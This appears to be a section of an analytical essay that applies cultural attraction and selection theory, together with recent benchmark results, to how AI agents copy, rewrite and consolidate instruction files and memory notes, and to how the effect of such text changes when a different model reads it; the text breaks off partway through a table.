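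That shared database is an ecological factor in the theory's terms, meaning one outside the learner's mind. Claidière and Sperber (2024), in *Cultural Attractors*, give the example of dry stone walls, which people build without mortar in many parts of the world. Each stone poses a new problem, so imitation and instruction can't teach the whole skill, but gravity and the shapes of the stones lead builders to similar solutions. Other factors are psychological, such as colour vision. For agents, the nearest counterpart to these psychological factors is a model's training.

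When a team changes models, the shared database stays in place, so it should push the new model toward the same note. A habit that came from the old model's training, such as a tendency to write long lists of warnings, will continue only if the new model's training also produced it. Attraction theory therefore predicts that what survives an upgrade will depend on which factors the old and new conditions have in common.

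### Four nested frames

Claidière and colleagues do not reject Darwin. They adapt a diagram of Godfrey-Smith's into four frames, each a special case of the one before:

- In the populational frame, one treats culture as a collection of fairly independent items of various types, whose frequencies can change.
- In the evolutionary frame, the frequencies at one time largely explain the frequencies at the next.
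- In the selectional frame, the items also reproduce, with variation, heritability and differences in fitness.
- In the replicative frame, replication is what secures the heritability.

Memetics puts culture in the replicative frame, and most mathematical models of cultural evolution put it in the selectional one. Claidière and colleagues think much of culture is evolutionary without being selectional.

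Stored text can fall into any of the four frames. Instruction files that Git copies whenever someone forks a project are replicative if the copies also differ in fitness. Notes that each model rewrites loosely from older notes could be selectional, or only evolutionary if the rewriting accounts for most of the change in the notes. Notes that models write from scratch after meeting the same faulty tests are only populational, because once we know about the tests, last month's number of such notes doesn't help us predict next month's.

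### The evolutionary causal matrix

To show how selection fits inside a broader theory, Claidière and colleagues introduce what they call an evolutionary causal matrix. It has a row and a column for each type of item. The entry $I_{XY}$ is the average number of items of type $Y$ that each item of type $X$ adds at the next time step. If $n_X(t)$ is the number of items of type $X$ at time $t$, then

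$$n_Y(t+1) = \sum_X I_{XY}\, n_X(t)$$

Entries on the diagonal, such as $I_{XX}$, measure how far a type promotes itself. The rest measure how far it promotes other types.

Their worked example is the Latin word "data", which English speakers pronounce either "dar-ta", closer to the Latin, or "day-ta", which fits English sound patterns better. The numbers are invented:

| | adds "dar-ta" | adds "day-ta" |
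|---|---|---|
| Each "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

People who hear "dar-ta" often turn it into "day-ta", and people who hear "day-ta" seldom do the reverse. Let "day-ta" start as one utterance in a thousand. After one step its share is 44%, after two it is 61%, and after three 70%. To find where it stops, let $r$ be the ratio of "dar-ta" to "day-ta". At equilibrium the ratio no longer changes, so

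$$r = \frac{5r + 0.1}{4r + 5}, \qquad 4r^2 = 0.1, \qquad r \approx 0.158$$

The share of "dar-ta" is then $0.158/1.158$, or 14%, and "day-ta" has the other 86%. The starting share doesn't appear in the calculation, so any other starting mixture would have led to the same shares.

This result comes entirely from people who hear one pronunciation and produce the other, not from selection. The two pronunciations have the same effect on their own frequency (both diagonal entries are 5), so without the off-diagonal entries "day-ta" would have stayed at one in a thousand.

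Claidière and colleagues set beside it a matrix with rows (4, 0.001) and (0.001, 5). Here almost every item produces only its own type, and the second type takes over because 5 is more than 4. The first type hangs on at about 0.1%, supplied by rare changes that act as mutations. When the off-diagonal entries are negligible, the equation becomes the standard one for selection among replicators:

$$f_X(t+1) = \frac{I_{XX}\, f_X(t)}{\sum_Z I_{ZZ}\, f_Z(t)}$$

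where $f_X$ is the share of type $X$. In this sense selection is a special case of attraction.

Both processes can also operate in one matrix, where they may oppose each other. For "dar-ta" to make up half of all utterances despite the pull of English sound patterns, its diagonal entry would have to rise from 5 to 8.9. Similarly, a wording that every model tends to rewrite could survive, but only if people copied it far more often than its rivals.

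A matrix can even have only zeros on its diagonal. In a folktale example, each memory of the tale leads to six hearings, and each hearing contributes a fifth of a new memory because listeners need to hear the tale five times to remember it. Neither memories nor hearings directly produce more of their own kind, yet the tale spreads by a factor of 1.2 over each full cycle. An agent's notes follow the same pattern when they shape a session whose transcript gives rise to new notes. Claidière and colleagues allow that one could count only the memories and treat the tale as reproducing, but this would ignore how people construct each version.

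They call the matrix a rudimentary sketch, and it has a gap that matters for agents. If a type has disappeared and no other type produces it, it can never return in the equation. But a model can rediscover a deleted rule by running the tests. Representing this would take an extra term for items that arise directly from the environment. Where that term is large, neither copying nor the transformation of older notes explains much.

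### Selection among several attractors

Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, accept for the sake of argument that people reconstruct ideas instead of copying them, and that attractors are strong. They deny that this makes selection unimportant. Their example is belief about the moon, which they represent by a number $x$. At $x = 0$ a person thinks that the moon is a conscious being with moods, and at $x = 1$ that it is a big rock. Someone could hold a mixed view, on which the moon is a rock on Mondays and has goals on Tuesdays, but such views are hard to keep in mind. A learner who hears one shifts it toward whichever extreme lies on the same side of a threshold $m$:

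$$\Delta x = \begin{cases} -\beta_0\, x & \text{if } x < m \\ \beta_1 (1 - x) & \text{if } x > m \end{cases}$$

The $\beta$s are the strengths of the two attractors. Learners also choose whom to learn from with probability proportional to $1 + sx$, so people who think of the moon as a rock have slightly more influence.

Henrich and Boyd simulated 200 people with both $\beta$s at 0.5, $s$ at 0.05 and $m$ at 0.6. With those values a learner removes half the remaining distance to the attractor each time, and after five rounds only about 3% of it is left. Nearly everyone is then close to 0 or 1, and the only thing that can still change much is the share $p$ of people near 1. It changes according to

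$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p\,(\bar{w}_1 - \bar{w})}{\bar{w}}$$

where $\bar{w}_1$ is the average influence of people near 1 and $\bar{w}$ is the average for everyone. This is again the equation for selection among replicators. A 5% advantage takes the rock view from 40% of the population to 99% in about 100 rounds.

The attractors thus have the same effect as accurate copying. No learner reproduces a teacher's belief exactly, but someone who learns from a rock-believer becomes a rock-believer, so the kind of belief is inherited even though its details are not. The stronger the attractors, the better this approximation becomes. It requires at least two attractors, because with only one, everyone ends up with the same kind of belief and there is no variation for selection to act on.

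Notes on the faulty tests could also have two attractors: advice to run the tests one at a time, and advice to give each test its own database. If models rewrite every note that mixes the two into one or the other, then whatever makes teams keep one more often will determine which becomes common.

Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, reply that Henrich and Boyd's model makes attraction deterministic, because a belief on one side of the threshold can never cross to the other. Sperber had described attraction as probabilistic, so some learners can end up at a different attractor from their teacher's. Acerbi and Mesoudi add, from the same exchange, that Henrich and Boyd placed the target of selection exactly on an attractor. If people instead admired mixed theories of the moon, the population would still settle on one of the extremes rather than on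 the mixed theories that selection favoured.

How much the crossings matter depends on how common they are. Take two types, give one of them Henrich and Boyd's 5% advantage, and let each act of learning switch type with probability $u$. The causal matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.05(1-u) & 1.05u \\ u & 1-u \end{pmatrix}$$

With no crossings, the favoured type takes over entirely. With crossings in 1% of cases it settles at 83%, and at 10% it reaches only 55%, barely more than it would without any advantage. For stored text, $u$ is the chance that a model rewrites one recommendation as the other. Switching models could raise $u$ sharply for a single step, even if each model is consistent with itself.

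Henrich and Boyd also show that a population can preserve a belief that its members learn badly. If each learner misjudges what any one teacher believes 20% of the time, but consults ten teachers and adopts the view that seems most common, the population's error rate is at most about 2%. A model that consolidates ten notes by keeping what most of them recommend could correct errors in the same way, but averaging the notes would not. Attraction theorists accept this result, since it is one of the two sources of stability they propose, and it is compatible with selectional models.

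### Where the accounts still disagree

Acerbi and Mesoudi think that much of the dispute over cultural attraction and selection is about words. If attraction includes every process that moves culture in a direction, then selection is a kind of attraction and the two can't be rivals. They call this broad definition the extended concept and prefer a narrow one, which covers only the changes that learners make to what they receive. Only the narrow concept competes with selection to explain why stored text persists.

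In their view, preservation and reconstruction are two ends of a continuum. Parents choose a baby's name from existing names and rarely alter it, so first names lie near the preserving end, while the story of Cinderella lies near the reconstructing end. Where something lies also depends on the level of detail considered. A retelling of Cinderella preserves the plot, reconstructs the sentences and may reuse many of the individual words.

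Acerbi and Mesoudi expect preservation where a task is opaque, so that people can't see why a procedure works, and where a near miss is worthless, as when someone gets only nine of the ten steps of a Windsor knot right. By this reasoning, a single instruction file could span most of the continuum. An unusual build command fails if one option is wrong, and the failure may not reveal the right option, so the command has to be copied exactly. General advice about testing can be reworded heavily and still be useful.

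Morin agrees that the balance varies from case to case, but he objects to one way of reconciling the theories. Acerbi and Mesoudi equate narrow attraction with guided variation, a model in which people first copy a trait and then improve it on their own. Morin argues that preserving and changing are often a single process. Many errors in medieval manuscripts began as corrections, when a scribe saw what looked like a mistake and restored what he took to be the original. Often he was probably right, and his text was closer to the source than a blind copy would have been. When he was wrong, the same skill led him to introduce a new error. A model that tidies an instruction file is much like the scribe, and its accuracy on one file is a poor guide to its accuracy on a more unusual one.

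Buskell objects that "attractor" has four meanings in the literature: a pattern in how individuals transform what they learn, a point around which variants cluster, a variant that grows more frequent, and an equilibrium at which the population settles. These coincide when attraction is the only process at work, but they differ in Claidière and Sperber's own model of smoking. As Buskell describes it, learners tend to shift toward five or 25 cigarettes a day, but they prefer to learn from people who smoke ten. The population clusters around five and 25 without that preference, but around ten when the preference is strong, even though no learner tends to shift toward ten.

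The "data" example has the same problem. Claidière and colleagues define an attractor as any type whose relative frequency tends to increase. "Day-ta" meets that definition when it starts at one in a thousand, but with the same matrix it falls to 86% when it starts at 95%. For stored text, the most useful of the four meanings is the tendency of individual models to transform what they read, because one can observe it without knowing what will happen to the whole population of files.

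### Experiments on copying and reconstruction

Experimenters often study transmission with chains of people, in which each person learns from the one before. *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission* notes that the two accounts frequently predict the same results, so these chains don't easily separate them. Acerbi and Mesoudi review several experiments that separate the accounts better by controlling what participants can see or do.

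In one experiment, by Flynn and Smith, adults watched someone retrieve a reward from a box. The demonstrator dragged some bolts with a tool, tapped the box, lifted a door and inserted the tool into a hole. Only the last two actions were useful. Some participants had a transparent box and could see this, while the others had an opaque one. When the experimenter gave the demonstration, adults tended to copy everything, even with the transparent box. When another participant gave it, those with the transparent box left out the useless actions, but those with the opaque box still copied them.

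The same kind of learner thus copied or reconstructed depending on who demonstrated and whether the mechanism was visible. Most directives in instruction files resemble the opaque box because they come without a reason. If models behaved like Flynn and Smith's participants, they would keep unexplained rules unchanged but might rework those whose purpose they could infer. People's behaviour is weak evidence about models, though, and a model may instead delete a rule whose purpose it can't infer.

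Eriksson and Coultas compared transformation with selection directly, using stories that contained more and less disgusting material. In one experiment, participants read a story and retold it to the next person in the chain, so they could alter it. In another, they could only choose whether to read a story and whether to pass it on unchanged. The more disgusting material did better in both. The less disgusting material vanished from the chains in which people could only choose, but some of it survived when people retold the stories. Acerbi and Mesoudi infer that selection had the larger effect here. The comparison is loose, because choosing and retelling are different tasks and one round of each need not be equivalent. The experiments do show that both processes can change a population of stories in the same direction, so an observer who saw only the final stories would have had trouble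 telling which process had produced them.

Outside the laboratory, Adamic and colleagues followed short texts on Facebook that asked readers to copy and paste them instead of pressing the share button, which would have preserved the original exactly. About 11% of the copies differed from their source. Some changes had a clear direction. Among conservatives, a sentence saying that no one should die for lack of affordable health insurance became one about government involvement in health care.

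### Combining selection and attraction

The philosopher Tim Lewens, in *Cultural Selection* (2024), argues that cultural adaptation doesn't have to come from selection, and he shows how to build explanations that combine selection and attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi's example of Dracula suggests what such an explanation looks like. Ghosts, zombies and vampires may be common because the human mind finds the undead easy to remember and reinvent. That doesn't explain why Dracula is so much better known than other vampires. His fame probably depends on which particular stories people chose to repeat.

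A hybrid explanation of an agent's note would similarly attribute some features to attraction and others to selection. Suppose that several models, working independently, have all written that the database tests need one worker. The shared database explains why they agree. Suppose also that one version names the `orders/` folder and that agents cite this version more often, so Codex ranks it higher and the others drop out. Selection then explains why the surviving note names the folder, but not why it recommends one worker. If a new model later rewrites the note and keeps the folder's name, that detail was inherited from the earlier version, unless the model found the name itself when it looked at the tests.

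## How faithfully agents copy and rewrite stored text

The name of the `orders/` folder can pass from an old note to a new one only if it survives what programs and models do to the text in between. They mainly copy a file, append to it, edit a passage in it, or regenerate the whole, which includes consolidating many notes into fewer. Fidelity tends to fall in that order. Fidelity matters because a useful variant can't spread if most of its descendants lose what made it useful.

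The amount of wording a rewrite keeps doesn't show whether the instruction still has the same effect. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) defines preservation as the percentage of a document that a rewrite keeps verbatim, in unbroken stretches. "Run the database tests one at a time" has eight words. Deleting "database" preserves seven of them, or 87.5%, but the instruction then covers every test in the project. The rewording from the earlier example, "Tests under `orders/` share a database; use one worker there", preserves two words at most but doesn't change the agent's behaviour. A study of fidelity therefore also has to measure content or usefulness.

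### Copying, appending and editing

Copying is exact for practical purposes. Git labels each saved file's contents with a fingerprint computed from them, so an error in a single character would change the fingerprint.

Appending doesn't change the wording of existing lines, however poor the new ones are, but a new line can change the effect of an old one by contradicting it. The main losses come from limits on length. In one condition of *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an experiment on an agent with a text memory, the memory holds the most recent turns of the day's conversation, cut to a maximum size. Unless the cut falls partway through it, an old turn is either kept exactly as written or lost entirely, which is closer to death than to mutation.

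To edit a passage, a model usually identifies it and supplies a replacement, and a program makes the change, which should leave the rest of the text identical. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested several edit formats with edits already known to be correct, so any failure came from the format. Search-and-replace, in which the program looks for a quoted passage, failed 11 times, each time because the quoted text occurred more than once in the document and the program changed the first match. It could make the same mistake in an instruction file that repeats a command under several headings. A format that uses line numbers had no failures.

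An edit can also turn into a rewrite. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system for making small corrections to manuscripts drafted by AI. In 25% of 192 jobs, the model's edit broke the system's rules, and the model rewrote a whole section instead. All 48 involved two kinds of fault, and in both the model tried to delete a line by submitting an empty replacement, which the system did not support. A small gap in a tool can therefore determine whether a model passes a text on almost intact or regenerates it.

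Models often regenerate text accurately. *TeXFix-Bench* (2026) tested them on repairing documents whose source code no longer compiled into a finished page. For every model, the median repair that compiled kept all of the text. But 13.6% to 18.5% of the repairs that compiled, depending on the model, lost or altered a material share of the document, and checking only that the file compiled would not have caught these errors.

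*CHASE* (2026) reports a more reassuring figure. Models in that study repeatedly rewrote documents to make them rank higher, and 93.0% of the accepted rewrites added no unsupported facts and removed no citations or quotations from the version they came from. The researchers concluded that accumulating corruption was unlikely to explain their results. That may be right, since one fault in a long document often changes little. But if every rewrite has an independent 93% chance of being clean, only 23% of documents would get through 20 rewrites without a fault, so long lineages need to be tested over more rewrites.

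### Ten round trips through a document

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built DELEGATE-52, a test of how faithfully models edit documents. It contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Checking every intermediate edit by hand would have been too expensive, so they paired each edit with a second one that undoes it. In one task, the model has to split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no record of the first, it has to merge the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts.

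For each field, a program breaks the original and the returned version into elements and scores how closely they match. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. The score measures content rather than wording, although it can't show which half of the round trip introduced an error.

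Laban and his co-authors put 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 interactions. These are seven of the results:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions (%) | Score after 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |
| GPT 5 Nano | 30.3 | 10.0 |

The 19 models lost about half of the content on average. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 started with almost the same score but ended 16 points apart, so a model's fidelity over one round trip is a poor guide to how much content will remain after ten.

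Most round trips do little damage, but a few lose ten points or more. For Claude 4.6 Opus, these large failures account for 86% of all the loss. The weakest models mostly delete material, while deletion explains only about a quarter of the loss for the two Claude models. The rest of their loss is content that is still present but wrong, which a reviewer is less likely to notice than missing content.

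Agents should preserve instruction files better than these scores suggest, because the files are shorter. The median set of instructions in Zarzycki's census is roughly 1,000 tokens. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of that size and 59.9% on documents ten times as long. In the main test, the context window also held documents on related topics that the edits didn't need. Without them, GPT 5.4's final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8%.

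When Laban and colleagues gave GPT 5.4 tools to read and write files and run code, it scored slightly lower than it had without them, at 68.3%. It wrote files out itself about as often as it changed them with code, so it often regenerated text it could have edited. The researchers had built only a basic agent, and working systems often add checks between steps. Microsoft Research's follow-up from May 2026, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test.

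The tested models are also no longer the newest. The final score rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, which OpenAI released only 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o. Current models probably lose even less, though we can't estimate how much less from this trend alone.

### Why the losses slow down

Claude 4.6 Opus scored 94.2% after one round trip. If it lost the same proportion each time, its score after ten would be

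$$0.942^{10} \approx 0.55$$

or 55%. The measured score was 73.1%. On the published figures, the average loss was 4.5% per round trip over the first five and 1.7% over the last five. The loss doesn't stop, however. In a longer run, GPT 5.4 went from 72.9% after 20 interactions to 58.7% after 100, or about 0.5% per round trip.

Part of the slowing comes from the design, because most sets of documents had fewer than ten different edits and the later round trips repeated earlier ones. To test the effect of this repetition, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 make and reverse a single edit ten times. It kept 87.1% of the content, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied. They suggest that a model repeating one task settles into a stable, if imperfect, cycle. An agent that consolidates its notes with the same prompt every night might settle into a similar cycle, though it also has new material to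 fit in.

Documents probably differ in how fragile they are, too. On the first round trip, 13.7% of Opus's runs had a large failure. At that rate, 77% would have had at least one by the tenth trip, but only 49.7% did. If fragile documents fail early and sturdy ones hardly fail, the average loss will fall even though no document has become safer.

Stored documents may also change until they are easier for the model to reproduce. Morin's faulty photocopier copies perfectly once the sheet is black. A model might similarly rework a document until it has the structure and phrasing the model tends to produce anyway, and then copy it almost unchanged. Later versions would closely resemble their parents, but much of the resemblance would come from the model, as it does with an attractor. DELEGATE-52 compares every version with the original, so its scores can't separate this from the other two explanations.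 Separating them would require comparing successive versions with each other and checking whether documents that started out different were becoming alike.

### Code and prose

Python was the only field in DELEGATE-52 in which most models scored at least 98% after all ten round trips, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Microsoft Research puts the average loss for Python below 1%, compared with 19–34% for strong models across all fields.

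Laban and colleagues also examined which features of a document protect it in single round trips by GPT 5.2. Repetitive text did better and natural prose worse, but each effect was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. They note that models tend to do best in fields such as code, where a program can check the answer during training.

Skills written as code should therefore change less in rewriting than notes written as prose. A single instruction file may contain both, so its build command may stay the same while the advice around it gradually changes, much as Acerbi and Mesoudi's reasoning would predict.

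GPT 5.2 also did worse on tasks that restructured a whole document, such as splitting, merging and classifying, than on local changes to strings of text. Consolidating a memory store is mostly merging and classifying.

### Consolidation over many rounds

A consolidated note is supposed to differ from its sources, so similarity to them is not a useful measure. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead measured the notes' effect on model performance in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*.

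Their clearest experiment used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without any memory, and had it write notes from the puzzles and their correct solutions. In the one-pass version, the model saw all 19 and wrote its memory in a single update. Its accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes. In the streamed version, it revised its memory after each puzzle, and by the tenth round it solved only about 54% of the puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the body puts the failures at 46%.) Both versions used the same puzzles, solutions and model, so the difference came from the schedule of rewriting.

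Chance may have inflated the starting score, since the researchers picked puzzles the model had already solved. They repeated the experiment ten times on a wider set of 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles could explain some of the drop after the first round, but it is unlikely to explain much of the drop between the first and tenth rounds, which compares two memories on the same puzzles.

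A good memory store can get worse as a model keeps updating it. In another test, GPT-5.4 wrote a memory store for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and then the much smaller GPT-5-nano kept updating it from the same records. Three other models tried the tasks using the store, and all three did worse as the updates went on. A team that moves its agent to a cheaper model could damage its notes in the same way. The smaller model may not be the whole cause, though, because GPT-5.4 also damaged its own notes on the puzzles.

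Nor does freedom to manage the memory solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four newer models a general-purpose coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete notes as it liked. Accuracy on the puzzles, in percent, went as follows:

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

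All four models improved at first and then declined. Measuring from the peak slightly exaggerates the decline, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. The paper states that every model fell back to its starting level or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 still scored eight points higher with its memory than without it at the end. The notes never helped GPT-5.5 much and eventually lowered its scores.

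Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to a few causes. Models merge lessons from tasks that only look alike. They also drop the conditions under which a lesson holds, so advice about putting an object somewhere interferes with tasks that require cleaning it first. When the stream of tasks is narrow, the notes fit those particular cases and fail on slight variations. Even one bad note can lower an agent's success rate. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, removing a single saved procedure helped because it had led the agent to keep clicking to the next page when it should have bought the item.

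### Keeping, deleting and rewriting

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents need to rewrite stored text at all. They set up two stores, one for raw records of puzzles with their solutions and one for general lessons. One group of agents had to consolidate in every round and could carry no raw records forward. A second group could keep, delete or consolidate each record. A third could only keep or delete.

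Agents that were free to choose kept mostly raw records and were about twice as accurate as those forced to consolidate. Agents that could only keep and delete records did at least as well as the free ones. When the researchers showed a model only the general lessons, its accuracy fell to what it was with no memory.

When an agent only keeps or deletes records, it selects among items that never change. This resembles the culling Godfrey-Smith describes, because the records don't multiply and all the new variation comes from new puzzles. In these experiments, keeping and deleting worked at least as well as any arrangement that let the model rewrite the records. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't do this indefinitely, because the records pile up and the agent can't easily combine what they contain.

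A further experiment removed parts of the update one at a time. GPT-5.4 processed the same stream of puzzles in every case:

| What the update could do | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes (the default) | 43.2 |
| Only add notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the raw records, with no consolidation | 76.6 |

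Zhang and colleagues blame rewriting in place more than any other single step. The table supports them if we compare the default with the third row, where the model could delete notes but not edit them. That change recovers 20.8 of the 33.4 points that separate the default from the raw records. But hiding the old notes from a model that could only add notes gains almost as much, 20.0 points. Forbidding both editing and deletion, with the old notes in view, gains only 6.8. Rewriting in place and letting the old notes influence the new ones both clearly do harm, and by these figures neither is much worse than the other.

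This result is a problem for a Darwinian account of consolidated memory. When the model couldn't see its old notes, the new ones it wrote weren't descended from them, yet they were more useful. Inheritance worked when a program copied the notes unchanged, but when the model read its earlier notes to write new ones, it mostly passed on mistakes. The result comes from one model and one kind of puzzle, though, and hiding the old notes might do more harm in work where lessons build on each other.

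### Drift in dates and certainty

Consolidation can also change a note's claims while keeping its subject. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined notes that models wrote from long conversations. In one case, a woman named Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy, and her friends were supportive in general. The model wrote that she was actively building the academy with their support. Each element came from the conversation, but the model turned her hope into work already under way and her friends' general support into support for the academy.

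Liu and Zhao tracked notes through repeated consolidation and counted how often the notes changed when something happened or whether it was planned, uncertain or done. With the model Gemma-4-31B, drift in dates rose from 8.4% of notes at extraction to 69.7% by the fourth round, and drift in status rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, drift in dates rose from 7.0% to 91.1%, and drift in status from 12.0% to 92.6%. Liu and Zhao call these trends descriptive because the set of notes and the writing conditions also varied between rounds. Both models are small by current standards, so stronger ones may preserve these details better.

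Agents that use a note depend on its details. When Liu and Zhao gave a model a distorted note in place of the correct one, its failure rate on later questions rose by 84 to 93 percentage points. Withholding a note that the question depended on raised the failure rate about as much.

For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a note that begins as "the team may move the order tests to separate databases" and ends as "the order tests use separate databases". An agent that believed the second version would run the tests in parallel, and they would fail at random again. The two notes have opposite effects despite their similar wording.

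### The error threshold

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much copying error selection could tolerate among the first self-copying molecules. His argument applies to anything that multiplies with errors.

Take one favoured variant in a large population. Suppose that it leaves $\sigma$ times as many copies per generation as the other variants do, and that each copy has a probability $Q$ of keeping the feature that gives it the advantage. Copies that lose the feature join the others, and for now assume that none ever regains it. If $x$ is the favoured variant's share of the population, its share in the next generation is

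$$x' = \frac{\sigma Q x}{\sigma x + 1 - x}$$

The share stops changing when $x' = x$, which gives

$$x^* = \frac{\sigma Q - 1}{\sigma - 1}$$

This is positive only if $\sigma Q > 1$, or $Q > 1/\sigma$. Below this level of fidelity, called the error threshold, errors remove correct copies faster than the variant's advantage replaces them, and the variant disappears even if it is the best available. A variant copied twice as often as its rivals survives if more than half of its copies are accurate, while one copied 5% more often needs more than 95.2% of them to be accurate.

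Whether selection can preserve stored text can depend on whether the unit is a whole file or a single rule. Suppose an instruction file has 50 rules and each rewrite has a 1% chance of spoiling each rule. The whole file then survives a rewrite intact with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, and a 5% advantage is far too small to preserve that exact combination of rules. For a single rule, $Q$ is 0.99, and the same advantage keeps the sound version in 79% of files. Selection might therefore maintain good rules in a population where it couldn't maintain good files, much as it preserves genes in sexual species even though reproduction breaks up each individual's combination of them.

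Copying a file is safely above the threshold, because $Q$ is so close to 1 that almost any advantage is enough. Appending also keeps the old lines above the threshold until a length limit removes them. Editing a passage is probably above it too, if the tool leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

The margin shrinks when an agent falls back from editing text to rewriting it. If we count the *TeXFix-Bench* repairs that kept at least 95% of the text as sound copies, $Q$ lies between about 0.82 and 0.86, and a variant would need an advantage of 16% to 23%. That is a large advantage, but a skill that works when its competitors fail could plausibly have it. Python code would need a much smaller advantage.

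Repeated consolidation of prose probably preserves details too poorly to meet the threshold. In Liu and Zhao's figures for Gemma, the number of notes with their certainty intact fell by roughly a third each round, so those notes would need a selective advantage of about 50% to offset the loss. For Qwen, the number fell by about half, which would require a twofold advantage. These are rough conversions from data that Liu and Zhao treat as descriptive, but only a large error would reverse the conclusion.

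How often a system rewrites a note also matters. If it consolidates a note four times for each time someone copies the note or chooses it over another, the relevant fidelity is $Q^4$. Even a model that keeps a detail 90% of the time in each rewrite then passes it on only 66% of the time. When a model rewrites a single memory store in place, there is no intact copy to make up for a bad rewrite unless someone has saved an old version.

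Attraction can restore lost features, which the calculation assumed never come back. A model that drops "use one worker" from its notes can recover the rule when the tests next fail, so the rule may persist even when copying is too inaccurate for selection to maintain it. But if a consolidation drops the date from a note that a client asked for serial tests until March 3, the model can't recover it from the tests or from its training.

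## What happens when a different model reads the same text

When a team switches models, the same instruction file can have a different effect, as in the example of the database tests. A useful file passes on its advantage only if its copies stay useful, so we need to know how useful they remain when a different model reads them. This problem differs from the damage that models do when they rewrite notes, because here the wording doesn't change.

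### Genotype, phenotype and reader

Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, the genes it carries, from its phenotype, the traits it develops. The range of phenotypes that one genotype produces across different environments is its norm of reaction. Many hydrangeas flower blue in acid soil and pink in alkaline soil, so two cuttings from one bush can differ in colour although their genes are the same. White varieties usually stay white in both soils, so their norm of reaction for flower colour is flat.

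For stored text, the wording corresponds to the genotype and the agent's behaviour to the phenotype. The model that reads the text is one of the conditions that affect the behaviour, along with the agent's tools and the project's code. Unlike the soil a plant grows in, the model produces the behaviour itself, but the comparison only requires that the same wording meet different conditions. The instruction "Run the database tests one at a time" has a flat norm of reaction if every model responds by using one worker for those tests only, but not if some models run the whole suite serially.

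Norms can also cross, so that a text helps one model and harms another. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on workplace tasks with and without skills. On infrastructure tasks, a set of model-written skills raised GPT 5.4's success rate from 50.0% to 56.3% but lowered GPT 5.4 Mini's from 60.0% to 48.7%.

### The no-file control

Suppose a team upgrades its model, keeps its instruction file, and finds that the agent still runs the database tests with one worker. To find out whether this behaviour came from the file, the team has to run the new model on the same tasks without it. If the model still uses one worker, the behaviour wasn't inherited through the text, even if the text was copied exactly.

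Let $B_r(x)$ be how often reader $r$ shows the behaviour when it has text $x$, and $B_r(\varnothing)$ how often it does so with no text. The effect is then

$$E_r(x) = B_r(x) - B_r(\varnothing)$$

If the old model used one worker in 90% of runs with the line and 20% without it, the line's effect was 70 percentage points. If the new model uses one worker in 90% of runs with or without it, the effect is zero. The behaviour has persisted through the upgrade, but it now comes from the model's training or from what the model notices about the tests. This comparison applies Endler's requirement that resemblance be partly independent of a common environment, and serves the same purpose as Sperber's condition about where the information comes from.

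Even if the line has an effect of zero, the model may still follow it when it is there and work out the answer when it isn't. But an agent with the line then does no better than one without it, so the line has no advantage for selection to act on.

The control, in which the new model works without the inherited text, can change how a result is interpreted. In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) had models develop skills from their own attempts at tasks, then gave the skills to other models. Gemini-3.5-Flash completed 87.3% of the household tasks in ALFWorld with a skill from the much smaller Qwen-3.5-4B, and 85.9% without any skill. The same skill had raised Qwen-3.5-4B from 24.4% to 53.7%, so nearly all of its effect disappeared when Gemini used it, although Gemini's 87.3% alone would have looked like excellent transfer.

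Some published measures leave out the control, which is the new reader's score without the inherited text. *SKILLADAM* (2026) describes a method for improving skills through repeated small edits. In its tests, GPT-5.4-mini received unchanged skills that had been developed with GPT-5.5. The paper reports "retention", the new reader's score divided by the original reader's score. By this measure, a skill from a rival method, SkillOpt, retained 76.1% of its performance on ALFWorld. But GPT-5.4-mini scored 66.4% with that skill and 73.1% with no skill, so the skill lowered its score by 6.7 points.

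A better ratio divides the new reader's gain over its no-skill score by the original reader's gain over its own. The table applies it to the skills that *SKILLADAM*'s own method produced:

| Test | Published retention (%) | Gain carried over (%) |
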